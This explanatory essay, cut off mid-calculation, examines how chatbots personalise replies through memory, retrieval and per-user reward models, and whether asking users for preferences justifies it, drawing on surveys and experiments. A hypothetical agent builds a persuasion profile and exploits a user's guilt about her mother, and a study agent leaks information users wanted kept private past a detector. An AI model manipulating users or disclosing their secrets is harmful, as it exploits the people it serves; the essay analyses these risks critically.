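# Personalised conversational agents and whether asking users for their preferences makes personalisation ethically acceptable

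## How conversational agents are tailored to individual users

A conversational agent is software that people talk or write to in ordinary language. Examples include chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, and the voice assistants on phones and smart speakers. The chatbots run on large language models, which are programs that learn how to continue a piece of writing from very large collections of text. Personalisation means changing how an agent behaves towards one user based on information about that user. For example, an agent might stop using emojis because the user switched them off, or suggest a quiet restaurant because of a remark the user made about crowded bars two months earlier.

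A common defence of personalising conversational agents is that users asked for it, because the company offered a choice, the user stated a preference, and the agent followed it. This defence concerns acceptability, which is whether the practice is morally justified. A product's popularity shows only acceptance, which is users' willingness to use a system or share data with it, and people have willingly used many things that were not morally justified. The strength of the defence depends on what the user actually said and on what the agent does with that and with the other data it has gathered.

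### Where the information comes from and what it changes

Some researchers use "personalisation" more narrowly. In *Responsible Personalisation*, a paper about robots that interact with people, Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) reserve the word for systems that infer things about an individual and store them in a "user model" that they keep updating. They call it customisation when the user picks the robot's voice from a menu, and adaptation when the robot turns to face whoever is speaking without keeping a record of who that is. They treat the three as regions on a continuum of control and inference, since real systems mix them. Chatbots mix them so thoroughly that the wider sense of "personalisation", which includes customisation, suits them better.

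The question of who controls personalisation is now a question about where information on users' preferences comes from. A stated preference is what a user says they want, unprompted or in answer to a question. A revealed preference is what a user's choices suggest they want, for example when they rate one reply above another or follow a suggestion. An inferred preference is what a system concludes a user wants, based on data the user did not give as an answer, such as a receipt in a mailbox.

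An agent can tailor its responses to what users request or to what it infers from their statements. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a user who once said they like Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. The system infers, harmlessly, that this preference should influence its suggestions. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 account of how ChatGPT's memory works, sorts preferences along similar lines. "Don't bring up Stan again" is an instruction about how to respond, "I'm vegetarian" is a personal constraint, and "I live near San Francisco" is an implicit preference, from which the system concludes that the user wants local options. Only the first is a request about the agent's behaviour.

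Personalisation also differs in what the information changes, and style-based personalisation changes how the agent speaks. ChatGPT, for example, has settings for warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists, each with the choices More, Default and Less. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* illustrates them with replies to a request for job-interview tips. The warmer reply opens with "You've got this", while the less warm one recommends company research and practised responses in an impersonal tone. The guidance for reduced warmth is to keep the same length and completeness, so the advice should not change with the tone. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls*, OpenAI says the settings affect tone and style but not capabilities.

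Context-based personalisation goes further by adapting the content, framing or emphasis of the agent's replies to the user's circumstances and values. OpenAI shows two replies to an identically worded request for help with a few free days in Singapore. Without memory, the agent suggests Marina Bay, food halls and cocktail bars. With memory, it suggests wildlife parks and air-conditioned breaks, and it puts restaurants with reservations ahead of food halls on the first night because the user dislikes "cramped solo seating".

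An agent can also vary the values it voices, praising thrift to one user and generosity to another. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) observe that human values differ too much for a single standard of good behaviour to fit everyone, and they build methods for fitting a model to each person. Finally, an agent can vary how it persuades, even when its advice and tone stay the same. One person is swayed by statistics, another by a deadline, another by the thought of letting somebody down. A record of which kinds of influence work on a particular person is called a persuasion profile.

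### The case of Maya

Maya, a fictional user, has just installed a conversational agent. On a short set-up form, she asks for a warm tone, short answers, memory of past chats and encouragement to save money. The form is one kind of preference elicitation, which is any procedure for getting users to state their preferences.

Over the next few weeks, the agent also infers two things that she never put on the form. She writes late in the evening and the plans she mentions tend to fall through, so it infers that she is lonely. It also infers that she responds to guilt, because charts of what her savings could earn made no difference to her spending, but she twice dropped a purchase when a reply mentioned the emergency fund she had promised her mother she would build.

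| What the agent works from | Source | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Warm tone | Stated | Style |
| Short answers | Stated | Style |
| Memory of past chats | Stated | The supply of information for everything else |
| A push to save money | Stated | Content and framing, and the values the agent voices |
| Maya is lonely | Inferred from timing and topics | Potentially tone, content and influence |
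| Maya responds to guilt | Inferred from her reactions | Means of influence |

### One message, step by step

One evening Maya types a question: should she buy a pair of headphones for 180 euros?

The language model behind a conversational agent does not itself remember individual users. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, a lawyers' guide to AI memory (Loomba and Leong, 2026), explains that a model's parameters, the billions of numbers fixed during training, almost never change because of something a user types. Instead, the application around the model sends the relevant history along with each new message, which the guide describes as "the model being handed its notes again and again". The guide distinguishes between what the model learned in training, the text it receives during a conversation, and what the application stores for later. Memory features work on the last two.

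The application first collects Maya's saved instructions. Developers steer an agent with a standing text, often called the system prompt, that accompanies every exchange. *Shaping your agent's personality*, OpenAI's guide for developers, describes a personality as a set of instructions in this text governing tone, level of detail and style. In an agent built this way, Maya's choices of warmth and brevity and her request to be pushed to save each become a sentence or two in the system prompt.

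The stored memories come next. These are notes about Maya from earlier conversations. When OpenAI launched saved memories in April 2024, ChatGPT wrote a note only on a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember a trip. A year later, the company added a background process called dreaming, which writes notes from past chats without being asked. The 2026 version also updates notes as time passes, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes a record of a past trip. Maya's notes might include her savings target, her mother's name, and a comment that she often seems to be on her own.

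The application may then search old conversations for more. To search by meaning, it can convert passages into lists of numbers called embeddings, arranged so that passages on related subjects get similar numbers, and look for those closest to the new message. The word "headphones" could bring back a chat about noisy neighbours, or one about a concert Maya ended up attending alone. If she has connected other accounts, the application searches those too. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), Google's technical account of its own system, describes a user who asks Gemini for restaurants near the hotel on an upcoming trip. The model issues searches, known as tool calls, for the booking in recent emails and for past restaurant reservations that show what the user likes. It can also draw on photos, earlier chats, search queries and YouTube history. According to OpenAI's *Memory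 in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT searches a user's history only when the context is likely to improve the response.

All of this has to fit into the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Gemini 3's window holds a million tokens (words or pieces of words), and Venkatachary reports that one user's emails and photos often exceed it by orders of magnitude. Google therefore uses "context packing", which selects and condenses the pieces that seem to matter for the request. Much of the personalisation happens at this step. It determines which facts about Maya are relevant to a pair of headphones, without her involvement.

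The finished prompt contains the company's rules, Maya's instructions, some notes, perhaps an excerpt or two, and her question. The model receives all of this as text and uses it to write its reply. Unless the notes are labelled, nothing in the prompt shows whether Maya or a background process wrote a particular sentence about her.

The application could then tell her that a 60-euro pair would do the job and that the difference covers a week of her savings plan. It could just as easily tell her that her mother would be sad to hear the fund had slipped again. Both replies would be kind and three lines long, and both would push her to save. If she closes the shop's page after reading the second, the application can store her reaction as fresh evidence that guilt works on her.

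Inferences can also be wrong. Venkatachary lists mistakes that Google has seen or expects. A fan of coffee shops asks for an Australian itinerary and gets one built around coffee. Someone who bought heavy metal tickets as a present for a brother gets concert suggestions. The model may propose an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has left, and it sometimes misses corrections, recommending a steakhouse a week after the user has explained that they don't usually eat steak. Loomba and Leong point out that such errors last when the system stores them. In their example, a user with a gluten allergy asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake, and the system wrongly infers that the user no longer has the allergy. Andriella and colleagues also warn that a system with little history of a person may fall back on stereotypes.

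ChatGPT may show users a list of the past chats, files or emails that contributed to a reply, though OpenAI cautions that the list may not show every factor and that the summary of what ChatGPT remembers can leave out details. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete the memory drawn from it, and the option "Don't mention this again" reduces future references but leaves the original source in place.

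### Training a model on one person's ratings

Everything in Maya's example changes the text that goes into the model and leaves the model alone. Cai and colleagues call this personalised input, and they contrast it with personalised parameters, where training gives each user some numbers of their own. The starting point is the ordinary way of training chatbots on human feedback. People compare two replies to the same prompt, and developers train a separate scoring program, the reward model, to give the preferred reply a higher score. They then train the chatbot to produce replies that score well. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of reply $y$ to prompt $x$, the usual assumption is that the probability of someone preferring reply $y^+$ to reply $y^-$ depends only on the gap between the scores:

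$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the scores until the choices people really made come out as probable. One person supplies far too few comparisons to train a whole reward model, so Cai and colleagues build each user's score out of shared parts:

$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{i,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

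The base functions $\phi_k$ are the same for everybody, and only the weights $w_{i,k}$ are specific to user $i$. One base function might score brevity and another warmth, although functions learned from data need not match any named quality. A new user starts with a common set of weights, and the method adjusts them over a few rounds using that user's own comparisons. If Maya keeps choosing the shorter of two replies, her weight on brevity goes up. The main idea is to choose the common starting weights and the base functions so that these few rounds work well on comparisons not used in the adjustment. The method also gives extra importance to users whose tastes are hard to fit, so that the majority does not dominate. The data record which reply Maya picked but not why she picked it.

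### What the products do in late 2026

The large assistants all personalise in broadly similar ways. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's memory can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Microsoft's Copilot also has long-term memory and connects to Gmail and Google Drive.

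Google launched Personal Intelligence that same month for paying subscribers in the United States. By late November, its product page, *Personal Intelligence*, described a beta for eligible adults worldwide, except in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria. For each prompt, the software checks whether custom instructions, past chats or connected apps could help with the answer. On a March help page, Google promised personalisation with "insights about you, your relationships, and people in your world". Users have been able to import memories from rival assistants since March, according to Google's *Release Notes*. Since May, some subscribers have had a daily briefing drawn from their mail, calendar and chats. In November, Google added a summary of what Gemini remembers, which users can view and change, according to Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini now lets you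 see everything it remembers about you*.

Claude adds topics to its memory during a chat without the user having to say "remember this", according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. It leaves out health, religion, politics and similar subjects unless the user turns them on. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists government ID numbers, criminal history, financial account numbers and immigration status as information that Claude leaves out even if the user wants it remembered.

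Agents vary widely in how much the user has to do before personalisation starts. Gemini's connections to Gmail and Photos are off by default, so the user has to turn them on. Its personalisation from past chats, however, was on by default when Google brought it to Canada. Claude's memory is on by default for individual accounts and off for company ones. An agent can therefore store information about users who have never opened its settings.

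Companies may also use this material to improve their models for everyone, rather than to tailor a model to one person. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts when a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" is on. Venkatachary writes that Google does not train Gemini directly on a user's inbox or photo library, but does train it on prompts and replies, and on the summaries, excerpts and inferences used to produce those replies. Google's launch announcement, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, gives the example of a car's number plate in a photo. Gemini can look up the number to answer a question, and the training is meant to teach the model that it can find such a number, without teaching it the number itself.

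### The argument from asking

Suppose Maya's sister reads the reply about their mother and objects. The company would naturally answer that Maya asked for warmth, memory and a push to save, and got them. This answer has five premises when spelled out.

1. Her answers report what she wants.
2. Giving them is valid consent to the adaptation made.
3. The preferences are her own.
4. Acting on them does not work against her interests.
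5. Influence she has consented to does not manipulate her.

Therefore the personalisation is acceptable.

Valid consent is competent, informed, voluntary and specific permission that makes an otherwise wrongful act permissible, as when a patient agrees to an operation. "The adaptation made" covers everything the agent does differently for Maya, including its use of guilt, and not only the four items on the form. Autonomy, the subject of the third premise, means governing one's life by one's own beliefs and values. Maya's interests are what is good for her, which can differ from what she wants on a particular evening. Manipulation is wrongful influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion, though philosophers dispute its exact definition.

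A critic can defeat the argument by refuting any one of its premises. Maya's sister might accept that Maya sincerely wants to save but deny that filling in a form permitted the remark about their mother. Or she might accept both claims but object that the agent has spent two months shaping what Maya wants. Defeating the argument would not show that the personalisation is wrong, because some other reason might justify it.

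## What users accept and what they refuse

Maya still talks to her agent most evenings, so she accepts it, but acceptance and ethical acceptability can each occur without the other. If the company secretly passed her chats to an insurer, she would happily keep using the agent as long as she did not know, but the practice would still be wrong. If a school gives its pupils an agent that explains algebra without doing their homework, they may hate it and return to one that gives them the answers, but the school has done nothing wrong.

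Surveys can also show what people judge to be acceptable. Someone can use a product she disapproves of, or approve of one she would never use. Participants in *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) therefore answered two separate questions about each proposed use of AI: whether anyone should develop it, and whether they would use it if it existed. Answers to the first question are closer to ethical judgements than usage figures are, because the question invites people to think beyond their own convenience. They are still opinions, and a survey of users leaves out everybody else the agent affects, such as Maya's mother, whose disappointment turns up in the agent's messages.

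At least a fifth of adults in the United States use AI chatbots while expecting increased use of AI to make their personal information less secure. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 49% of adults use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, though the wording of the question changed in between. In the same February survey, 71% said increased use of AI would make their personal information less secure, so the two groups must overlap by at least 20% of adults. Expecting this is not the same as morally disapproving, but it does mean that these people's use of chatbots doesn't show they are at ease about their data.

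### Weighing the benefit against the disclosure

A common explanation is the privacy calculus, according to which people compare what they expect to gain and lose by disclosing something, and disclose it when the gain looks larger. If Maya lets the agent remember her, she no longer has to explain her savings plan every night, but she loses some control over a record of her evenings. Because the comparison depends on what she expects, it leaves out any risk she has never heard of, however serious.

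*Does Reluctance to Share Personal Data Reduce Citizen Demand for Personalized Services?* (2024) reports a survey experiment on two imaginary public services, a scholarship and a medical check-up, each tailored to the person. Some participants read about the benefits, some about how the service would use their data, and some about both. The requirement to share data lowered interest by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points, while a detailed description of the benefits raised it by 4.5 points for the scholarship and 5.5 for the check-up. These effects are small, and participants didn't hand over any data. Still, the description of benefits outweighed the mention of data, so whoever writes that description has some influence over people's interest in the service.

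Users weigh the benefits of personalisation against the loss of privacy, but the data that make a service more useful also make them warier of it. Researchers call this the personalisation-privacy paradox. For example, the more an agent knows about where Maya eats, the better its restaurant suggestions, but it also bothers her that the agent knows.

In autumn 2019, before today's chatbots, researchers surveyed about 3,200 people in Germany, Great Britain and the United States about shopping sites, search engines and social media, publishing the results in 2021. Large majorities accepted tailored suggestions for films and music, from 77% in Germany to 88% in the United States, but majorities in all three countries objected to services recording and using their browsing and search history. The researchers said a person shows an "acceptability gap" if she rates personalised services, on average,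 as more acceptable than the collection of the information behind them. They measured the gap separately for data that services record, such as location, and for facts about the person, such as age or political views. Between 64% and 75% of respondents, depending on the country, showed a gap for both kinds of information.

The researchers offered two explanations for the acceptability gap. People may value both privacy and convenience, live with a compromise, and admit to the conflict when asked. Or they may not realise how much a service depends on their data. If the second explanation is right, the gap weakens the argument from asking, because a person who does not know what data a service needs has not accepted its collection merely by asking for the service. People also cared about the purpose of personalisation. In Germany and Britain, 61% rejected personalised political advertising,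 as did 51% in the United States, although most of them accepted shoe recommendations from a website.

### What people are willing to tell a chatbot

Respondents in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) were willing to give a chatbot access to their chat history in exchange for more personal replies, but not to their search history, their email, or the data and apps on their devices. Google's Personal Intelligence can draw on email and search queries, which is roughly the access these respondents said they would refuse. Some of them might well turn it on when they had a real trip to plan. The privacy calculus predicts this, because the benefit would then be immediate.

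In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked about methods of personalisation rather than sources of data. They brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbots' replies two years earlier. After talking with four models, the participants judged six ways of personalising an agent by how useful each seemed, how comfortable they would be with it, and how much autonomy it left them. The three judgements were so closely correlated that the researchers combined them into one acceptability score out of 100.

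Methods that rely on the user's own judgement, such as stating preferences or rating replies, averaged 74.2, compared with 52.5 for methods that infer things without asking. The lower score is lukewarm but far from refusal. Participants liked the use of psychological traits and bodily responses least. They placed chat history in the middle because they found it useful but felt that it reduced their autonomy. They had also volunteered twice to tell researchers their preferences, so they may be fonder of answering questions than most people are. When describing the behaviour they hoped for from an agent, 49.8% mentioned personalised guidance, up slightly from 42.2% two years earlier, in 2023.

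Memory in a real product looks rather different from what these participants preferred. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Zannettou, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. Although 84% of the entries were directly grounded in what the user had said, the system had created 96% of them on its own initiative, and 52% contained psychological insights about the user. Users in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) liked the continuity that memory brings and having to repeat themselves less. They also wanted fine control over what the system keeps and a clear view of what happens to it.

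### When a personal suggestion puts people off

A suggestion can annoy a user even when it suits them perfectly. Reactance is psychologists' term for the resistance people feel when they sense pressure on their freedom to choose. An agent that seems to have too much information about a user can provoke this reaction, even if it only recommends a restaurant.

Laban and Araujo (2022), in *Don't Take it Personally*, tested how much the apparent source of a suggestion matters. Their 266 participants in the United States named a favourite cuisine, a budget and a location, and then received restaurant suggestions. Some read that the suggestions were based on their answers, while others read that they were based on their online behaviour and social media, which was untrue because the software could not see either. Some participants used a chatbot called Emma, which said hello and wrote in the first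 person, and others used an ordinary website with buttons.

People who believed that Emma had drawn on their online behaviour rated the risk of using it 1.14 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who believed it had used their answers. They also trusted it 0.53 points less and felt 0.67 points less in control. They were 0.77 points less inclined to follow its suggestion, even after the researchers allowed for risk, trust and control. On the website, the mention of online behaviour also raised perceived risk and lowered trust, but it had no clear effect on sense of control. Any reluctance to follow the website's suggestions was explained entirely by the higher perceived risk and lower trust. People seem to mind more about the source of the information when the software talks to them like a person.

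The restaurants were fictional and little was at stake, so the exact effect sizes may not carry over to advice about money or health. The experiment is useful here because everybody answered the same three questions and only the explanation differed. A company could therefore gain the extra trust by telling users that a suggestion is based on their answers, whether or not it is. Whether an honest explanation also weakens the agent's influence is a separate question.

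Users' resistance to personalisation can fade with use. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about personal relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot had no information about participants in one group, received summaries of earlier conversations in a second, and received a profile in a third. The profile was drawn from a long questionnaire that participants had completed beforehand, believing it to be an eligibility check for the study.

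After the first day, people in both personalised groups were less willing to take the chatbot's advice than people in the plain group, by about 0.4 standard deviations. Akbulut and colleagues suggest reactance, since a chatbot that has information about a stranger can seem presumptuous. This cannot fully explain the result, because on the first day there were no earlier conversations to summarise, so the chatbot with memory had no more information about users than the plain one. The only difference was its instructions to personalise replies, which the researchers note may explain the result.

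Readiness to take advice then rose in all the groups, and the people with questionnaire profiles caught up most quickly. Participants also rated sharing intimate information with an AI as more acceptable, by 0.74 points on average, and personalisation made no clear difference. Because the study had no group without a chatbot, the rise might partly come from answering the same questions twice. But if five days of chatting can change what people find acceptable, a survey of long-standing users partly measures how used to chatbots they have become. Users also like agents that share their opinions, which is another reason to be cautious about relying on their approval.

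### Stating a preference and letting the agent act on it

So far, asking seems to help. Users give higher ratings to methods that ask for their preferences, and they trust suggestions more when they think the suggestions are based on their own answers. Their reaction changes when an agent acts on an answer.

Richards, Vythilingam and Formosa (2023), in *A principlist-based study of the ethical design and acceptability*, asked which ethical principles matter most to people who interact with artificial social agents, which include chatbots, talking avatars and social robots. They used five principles from an existing framework: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm, including harm to privacy), autonomy, justice, and explicability (being able to find out why a system did something and hold somebody to account for it). In 2020, 268 participants, mostly psychology students,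 read or acted out scenarios and rated the agents' behaviour from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

In one scenario, Sam, an avatar that guides new students, asks how a student likes to study and then signs the student up for a study group that fits the answers. Participants rated this 2.61 on average, well below the neutral 4. Hundreds of written comments said that the user should have the choice, and one complained that "Sam has now turned too controlling". The same participants gave 5.10 to Sofia, an imaginary AI therapist whose looks, voice and personality adapt to each user's preferences and background. They accepted an agent that adapted to what users had told it, but not one that used those answers to make a decision for them.

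| What the agent does | Average rating out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Explains the reasons for its recommendations | 5.51 |
| Adapts its appearance, voice and personality to the user | 5.10 |
| Reports a user it judges suicidal, against his wishes | 4.23 |
| Answers personal messages on the user's behalf | 2.66 |
| Joins a study group for the user, based on stated preferences | 2.61 |
| Starts with a privacy setting the user never approved | 2.41 |
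| Uses a girl's data to work out which careers suit her | 1.92 |

Richards and colleagues conclude that people are most sensitive about autonomy, justice, explicability and the privacy of their data. Their results don't establish a ranking of the principles, because the scenarios differed. Every scenario about autonomy showed an agent violating it, except for a few where it was a secondary theme, while no scenario about beneficence showed an agent failing to do good. The low scores for autonomy may therefore reflect the choice of scenarios as much as people's views of the principle. An earlier short report on Sam, *The Ethical Acceptability of Artificial Social Agents* (Vythilingam, Richards and Formosa, 2022), also found the strongest objections where the agent took a decision away from the student.

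Both papers suggest that asking users for their preferences may not be enough to make an agent ethically acceptable. The ratings support a narrower claim, that a user who tells Sam they like studying in groups has not given it permission to sign them up for one. The students rejected this help, though they might have had no complaint if Sam had first asked, "Shall I sign you up?" The suicide scenario complicates this, because participants slightly favoured the agent reporting a user who had plainly said he wanted nobody told. Their judgements therefore depended on more than whether the agent had asked.

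### An experiment with off-limits information

The agent in Maya's story talks only to her. Other agents write to colleagues and relatives on their users' behalf, and can reveal a secret in doing so. For *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built such an agent and tested it with 450 people in the United States.

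Each participant first gave real personal information for one of two situations, a weekly meeting at work or a family discussion of travel plans. Some of it was harmless, and the rest was information the participant explicitly did not want the others in the conversation to know. The agent then joined a text chat as the participant's representative, alongside two simulated colleagues or relatives whose lines were mostly scripted. Afterwards, participants reported how worried they were about privacy, how much they trusted the agent, and how willing they would be to use it.

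The experiment varied what the agent could see and how independently it could act, with three levels of each, making nine groups of 50 people. The agent could see everything the participant had supplied, everything except the off-limits items, or nothing. In some groups, the participant had to approve or edit every message before it went out. In others, the agent sent messages on its own but stopped for approval when a separate program, the detector, flagged something sensitive. In the rest, the agent sent every message and the participant could only watch.

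The figures below give the change in participants' ratings compared with an agent that had full access.

| What the agent could see | Privacy concern | Trust | Willingness to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything except off-limits items | −1.39 | +0.88 | +1.10 |
| Nothing | −2.07 | +0.97 | +0.97 |

Respecting participants' limits brought most of the relief that came from giving the agent no information, and participants were about as willing to use an agent that respected their limits as one that knew nothing about them. Everyone in the experiment had said what they wanted kept from the others, including the people whose agents had full access and ignored those limits. The asking was the same for all participants, and the ratings improved when the software followed their answers. The researchers deliberately created an ideal case by removing the off-limits items before the agent could see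 them. A product that keeps such items in memory and only instructs the model not to mention them would offer less protection.

Counterintuitively, participants felt more in control when the agent sent messages on its own and stopped only for risky ones than when they had to approve every message, by 0.48 points. They also worried less about privacy and trusted the agent more, and full access caused a smaller drop in their trust and a smaller rise in their concern. Zhang and colleagues suspect that constant requests for approval tire people out and make the work feel like theirs again. People who could only watch gave much the same ratings as people who approved everything.

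Participants whose agent stopped for risky messages also noticed leaks somewhat more often. When the agent had full access, 68% of them recognised that it had used information they wanted kept private, compared with 62% of those who approved every message and 58% of those who could only watch. Each group had 50 people, so the gap between 68% and 62% is three people, which is too few to establish that selective checks make people more alert. Nearly four in ten of those who approved every message failed to recognise a leak in messages they could read and edit before sending.

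The detector also made mistakes. When the researchers compared its decisions with human judgements of all 2,250 messages, they found only three false alarms but 61 missed disclosures, about one in six. An agent that stops to ask only when the detector flags a message would send those disclosures without asking, while its user might feel well protected.

### Feeling in control and being in control

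Feeling in control of their personal information can even put people at greater risk. Laura Brandimarte, Alessandro Acquisti and George Loewenstein called this the control paradox in 2013. In their experiments, people who felt more control over the release of their information were more willing to disclose sensitive things. They can end up more exposed than people who had less control and disclosed less. This is partly because people respond to the control they have when disclosing information and pay less attention to their lack of control over who sees it later and what those people do with it.

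Maya's form offers that kind of control. She can switch memory on and off, and knowing this may make her more willing to tell the agent about her promise to her mother. The switch controls whether the application stores the promise, but not whether the agent later uses it to make her feel guilty. She may also misjudge how much she has told the agent. In the five-day study, Akbulut and colleagues counted personal details in the conversations and found that the number grew faster when the chatbot had memory, but participants did not report disclosing more than the plain group did.

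Asking users for their preferences tends to make them more accepting. It gives them a method they prefer, a source they trust and a sense of control, and it may lead them to reveal more. These effects don't depend on the company treating the answers well. Suppose two companies show Maya the same form. One builds an agent that keeps to her answers, while the other stores them and lets its agent use whatever works on her. Unless she notices the difference, she will trust both agents equally and tell them the same things. Many people in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues did not notice. The second company wrongs Maya even if she accepts its agent, while the first may not. To defend itself, the first company would have to point to what she meant by her answers and what they allowed it to do.

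## Stated preferences and how an agent asks for them

The first premise of the argument from asking is that Maya's answers report what she wants. This is easy to check for emojis, because she can switch them off, and back on if she misses them. It is harder to check for the push to save money, because "what Maya wants" can mean several things that sometimes conflict.

### Five kinds of preference

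Her stated preference is for encouragement to save, which she ticked on the form. If she buys the 180-euro headphones, her revealed preference is for the headphones over another week's progress on her savings plan. Her inferred preference is for company, which the agent may well be right about, though she has never said so.

An informed preference is what a person would want if she knew the relevant facts and had thought about them. Maya asked the agent to remember past chats, but if she had known that it would also record which remarks made her drop a purchase, she might have asked for memory without that record. Nobody can observe an informed preference directly, so the closest a company can get is to give her the facts and ask again. A second-order preference is a preference about one's own preferences. For example, Maya wants the headphones but wishes she cared less about gadgets.

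Stated and revealed preferences often differ. According to *Alignment Revisited* (2025), people's statements tend to reflect their ideals, their intentions or what sounds respectable, while their choices reflect real constraints and trade-offs. Choices are not necessarily better evidence of what people want. Maya may have asked for a push to save because she knew what she would buy without one. If the agent gave her purchases more weight than her request, it would stop encouraging her when she had wanted the help. A mismatch between her answers and her behaviour therefore doesn't refute the first premise on its own.

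### Forms and sliders

Forms take little effort to set up, and users can easily review and change their answers. But a form covers only what the designer thought of, in the designer's words.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared people's stated preferences with their later ratings of AI replies. Their data came from an earlier study. Kirk and colleagues brought some of its participants back two years later. The 1,396 participants first said how much seven qualities of an AI's replies mattered to them, including factuality, creativity and safety. They then rated 29,347 replies from 21 models. Among replies to the same prompt, length was the feature most strongly associated with high ratings, although the survey had not mentioned it. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher on a 100-point scale.

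The researchers also measured features of the text that were meant to match the seven qualities, such as the number of cautionary phrases for safety. On average, people who gave a quality high priority did not clearly favour the matching feature more than others did, but they gave higher ratings to models that other participants perceived as strong on that quality. Their stated priorities were therefore related to their impressions of replies, but gave little guidance on how to write them.

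Concrete requests were more informative. People who had asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight in later conversations. If the same holds for Maya, her request for short answers is a better guide than her request for a warm tone, which might mean a friendly greeting, praise or a question about her day. But the participants made their requests after reading some replies, and Maya filled in her form before she had seen any.

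### Comparisons and scenarios

Pairwise comparison lets users express preferences without having to describe them. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026), for example, presents a system in which users enter prompts, see answers side by side and pick the one they prefer. The system uses these picks to match each user with a model. However, users can only choose among the answers shown, and their choices don't show why they preferred an answer, for example whether they liked its advice or its humour.

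Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared how well AI agents predict people's choices from their past choices and from their written instructions. The 267 participants chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them, with real money at stake. The researchers gave one agent a participant's choices and another the same participant's instructions, then checked both agents' predictions against the participant's own choices in 13 new pairs. The agent given the choices was right 74% of the time, and the agent given the instructions was right 71% of the time. Two past choices were enough to make predictions as accurate as those based on the instructions.

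The problem seems to be putting preferences into words, because instructions written by an AI worked about as well as the choices. Participants were also no better than chance at picking the more accurate of the two agents when they had to entrust their decisions to one.

The gap of three percentage points is small, and the test favours choices over instructions because it measures success by further choices. If a participant wrote "keep me away from long shots" and then gambled on one, the result would count against the instructions, even though the agent might have done exactly what the participant hoped for.

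An agent can describe a particular scenario and ask the user what they would want in it. The answer can reveal things that a ranking misses. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, imagine two diners, Nate and Kate, who both prefer a fashionable restaurant that takes no reservations to a mediocre one that does, and by the same margin. They agree that they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the fashionable one. Nate takes the chance and Kate books the mediocre place, because they feel differently about risk. An agent that had only their rankings and the odds could not tell which of them would take the chance.

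The weakness of scenarios is that they are hypothetical, and Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that hypothetical choices about risk don't predict actual ones. Maya can cheerfully say that she would want to be told if her job application was dull, but she may feel differently at midnight when it is due in the morning.

### Questions the model chooses

An agent can also make up its own questions. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, call this generative active task elicitation, or GATE. They had GPT-4, a language model, question people in one of three ways. It asked yes-or-no questions, asked open questions about, say, their hobbies, or invented examples for them to judge, such as an article on fusion cooking. After up to five minutes, the model used the conversation to predict the person's answers to new cases. Each of the 388 participants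 answered questions on one of three subjects: which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept.

The researchers compared these conversations with short paragraphs in which other participants described their preferences. The model's questions led to better predictions in six of ten comparisons. Yes-or-no questions did better than the paragraphs on all three subjects, though the study was too small to rule out chance on the subject of stealing bread. People generally found answering questions less demanding than writing.

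For email addresses, the model's predictions were slightly worse with participants' written descriptions of their preferences than with no information. This may be chance, but some participants had described preferences they turned out not to have. One wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, and later accepted one ending in .edu. The rule presumably came to mind more easily than its exceptions. A model that invents examples can show the user an .edu address, if it generates one.

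Being asked also changes how people treat the reply. In Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), *Is That Clear?*, 180 people worked through everyday decisions with an assistant. Half first answered two questions about their preferences, and the other half received a reply straight away. Two of every three replies broke a requirement that participants could see on screen. For example, someone who said she preferred to install a smart lock herself got a plan for doing so, but the lock would take two weeks to arrive and she needed it within one.

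People who had answered questions felt better understood. They spent an average of 55 seconds reading each reply, compared with 81 in the other group. They accepted more of the correct replies unchanged (76% against 61%), but also more of the faulty ones (52% against 39%), especially when the mistake was in a part of the decision they had been asked about. The questions also made the replies fit their preferences better, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting better-fitting replies. Either way, people who had been asked objected less, and users' objections are one of the main ways to discover that an agent has misread an answer.

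### What a yes is worth

Suppose the agent has to work out whether Maya wants blunt criticism. Before asking, it gives this a probability of 0.5. It then asks whether it should tell her plainly when something she has written is bad. Some people who want bluntness hesitate to say so, and some who don't want it say yes out of politeness or bravado. Say that the probability of a yes is 0.8 if she wants blunt criticism and 0.3 if she doesn't. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, one yes gives

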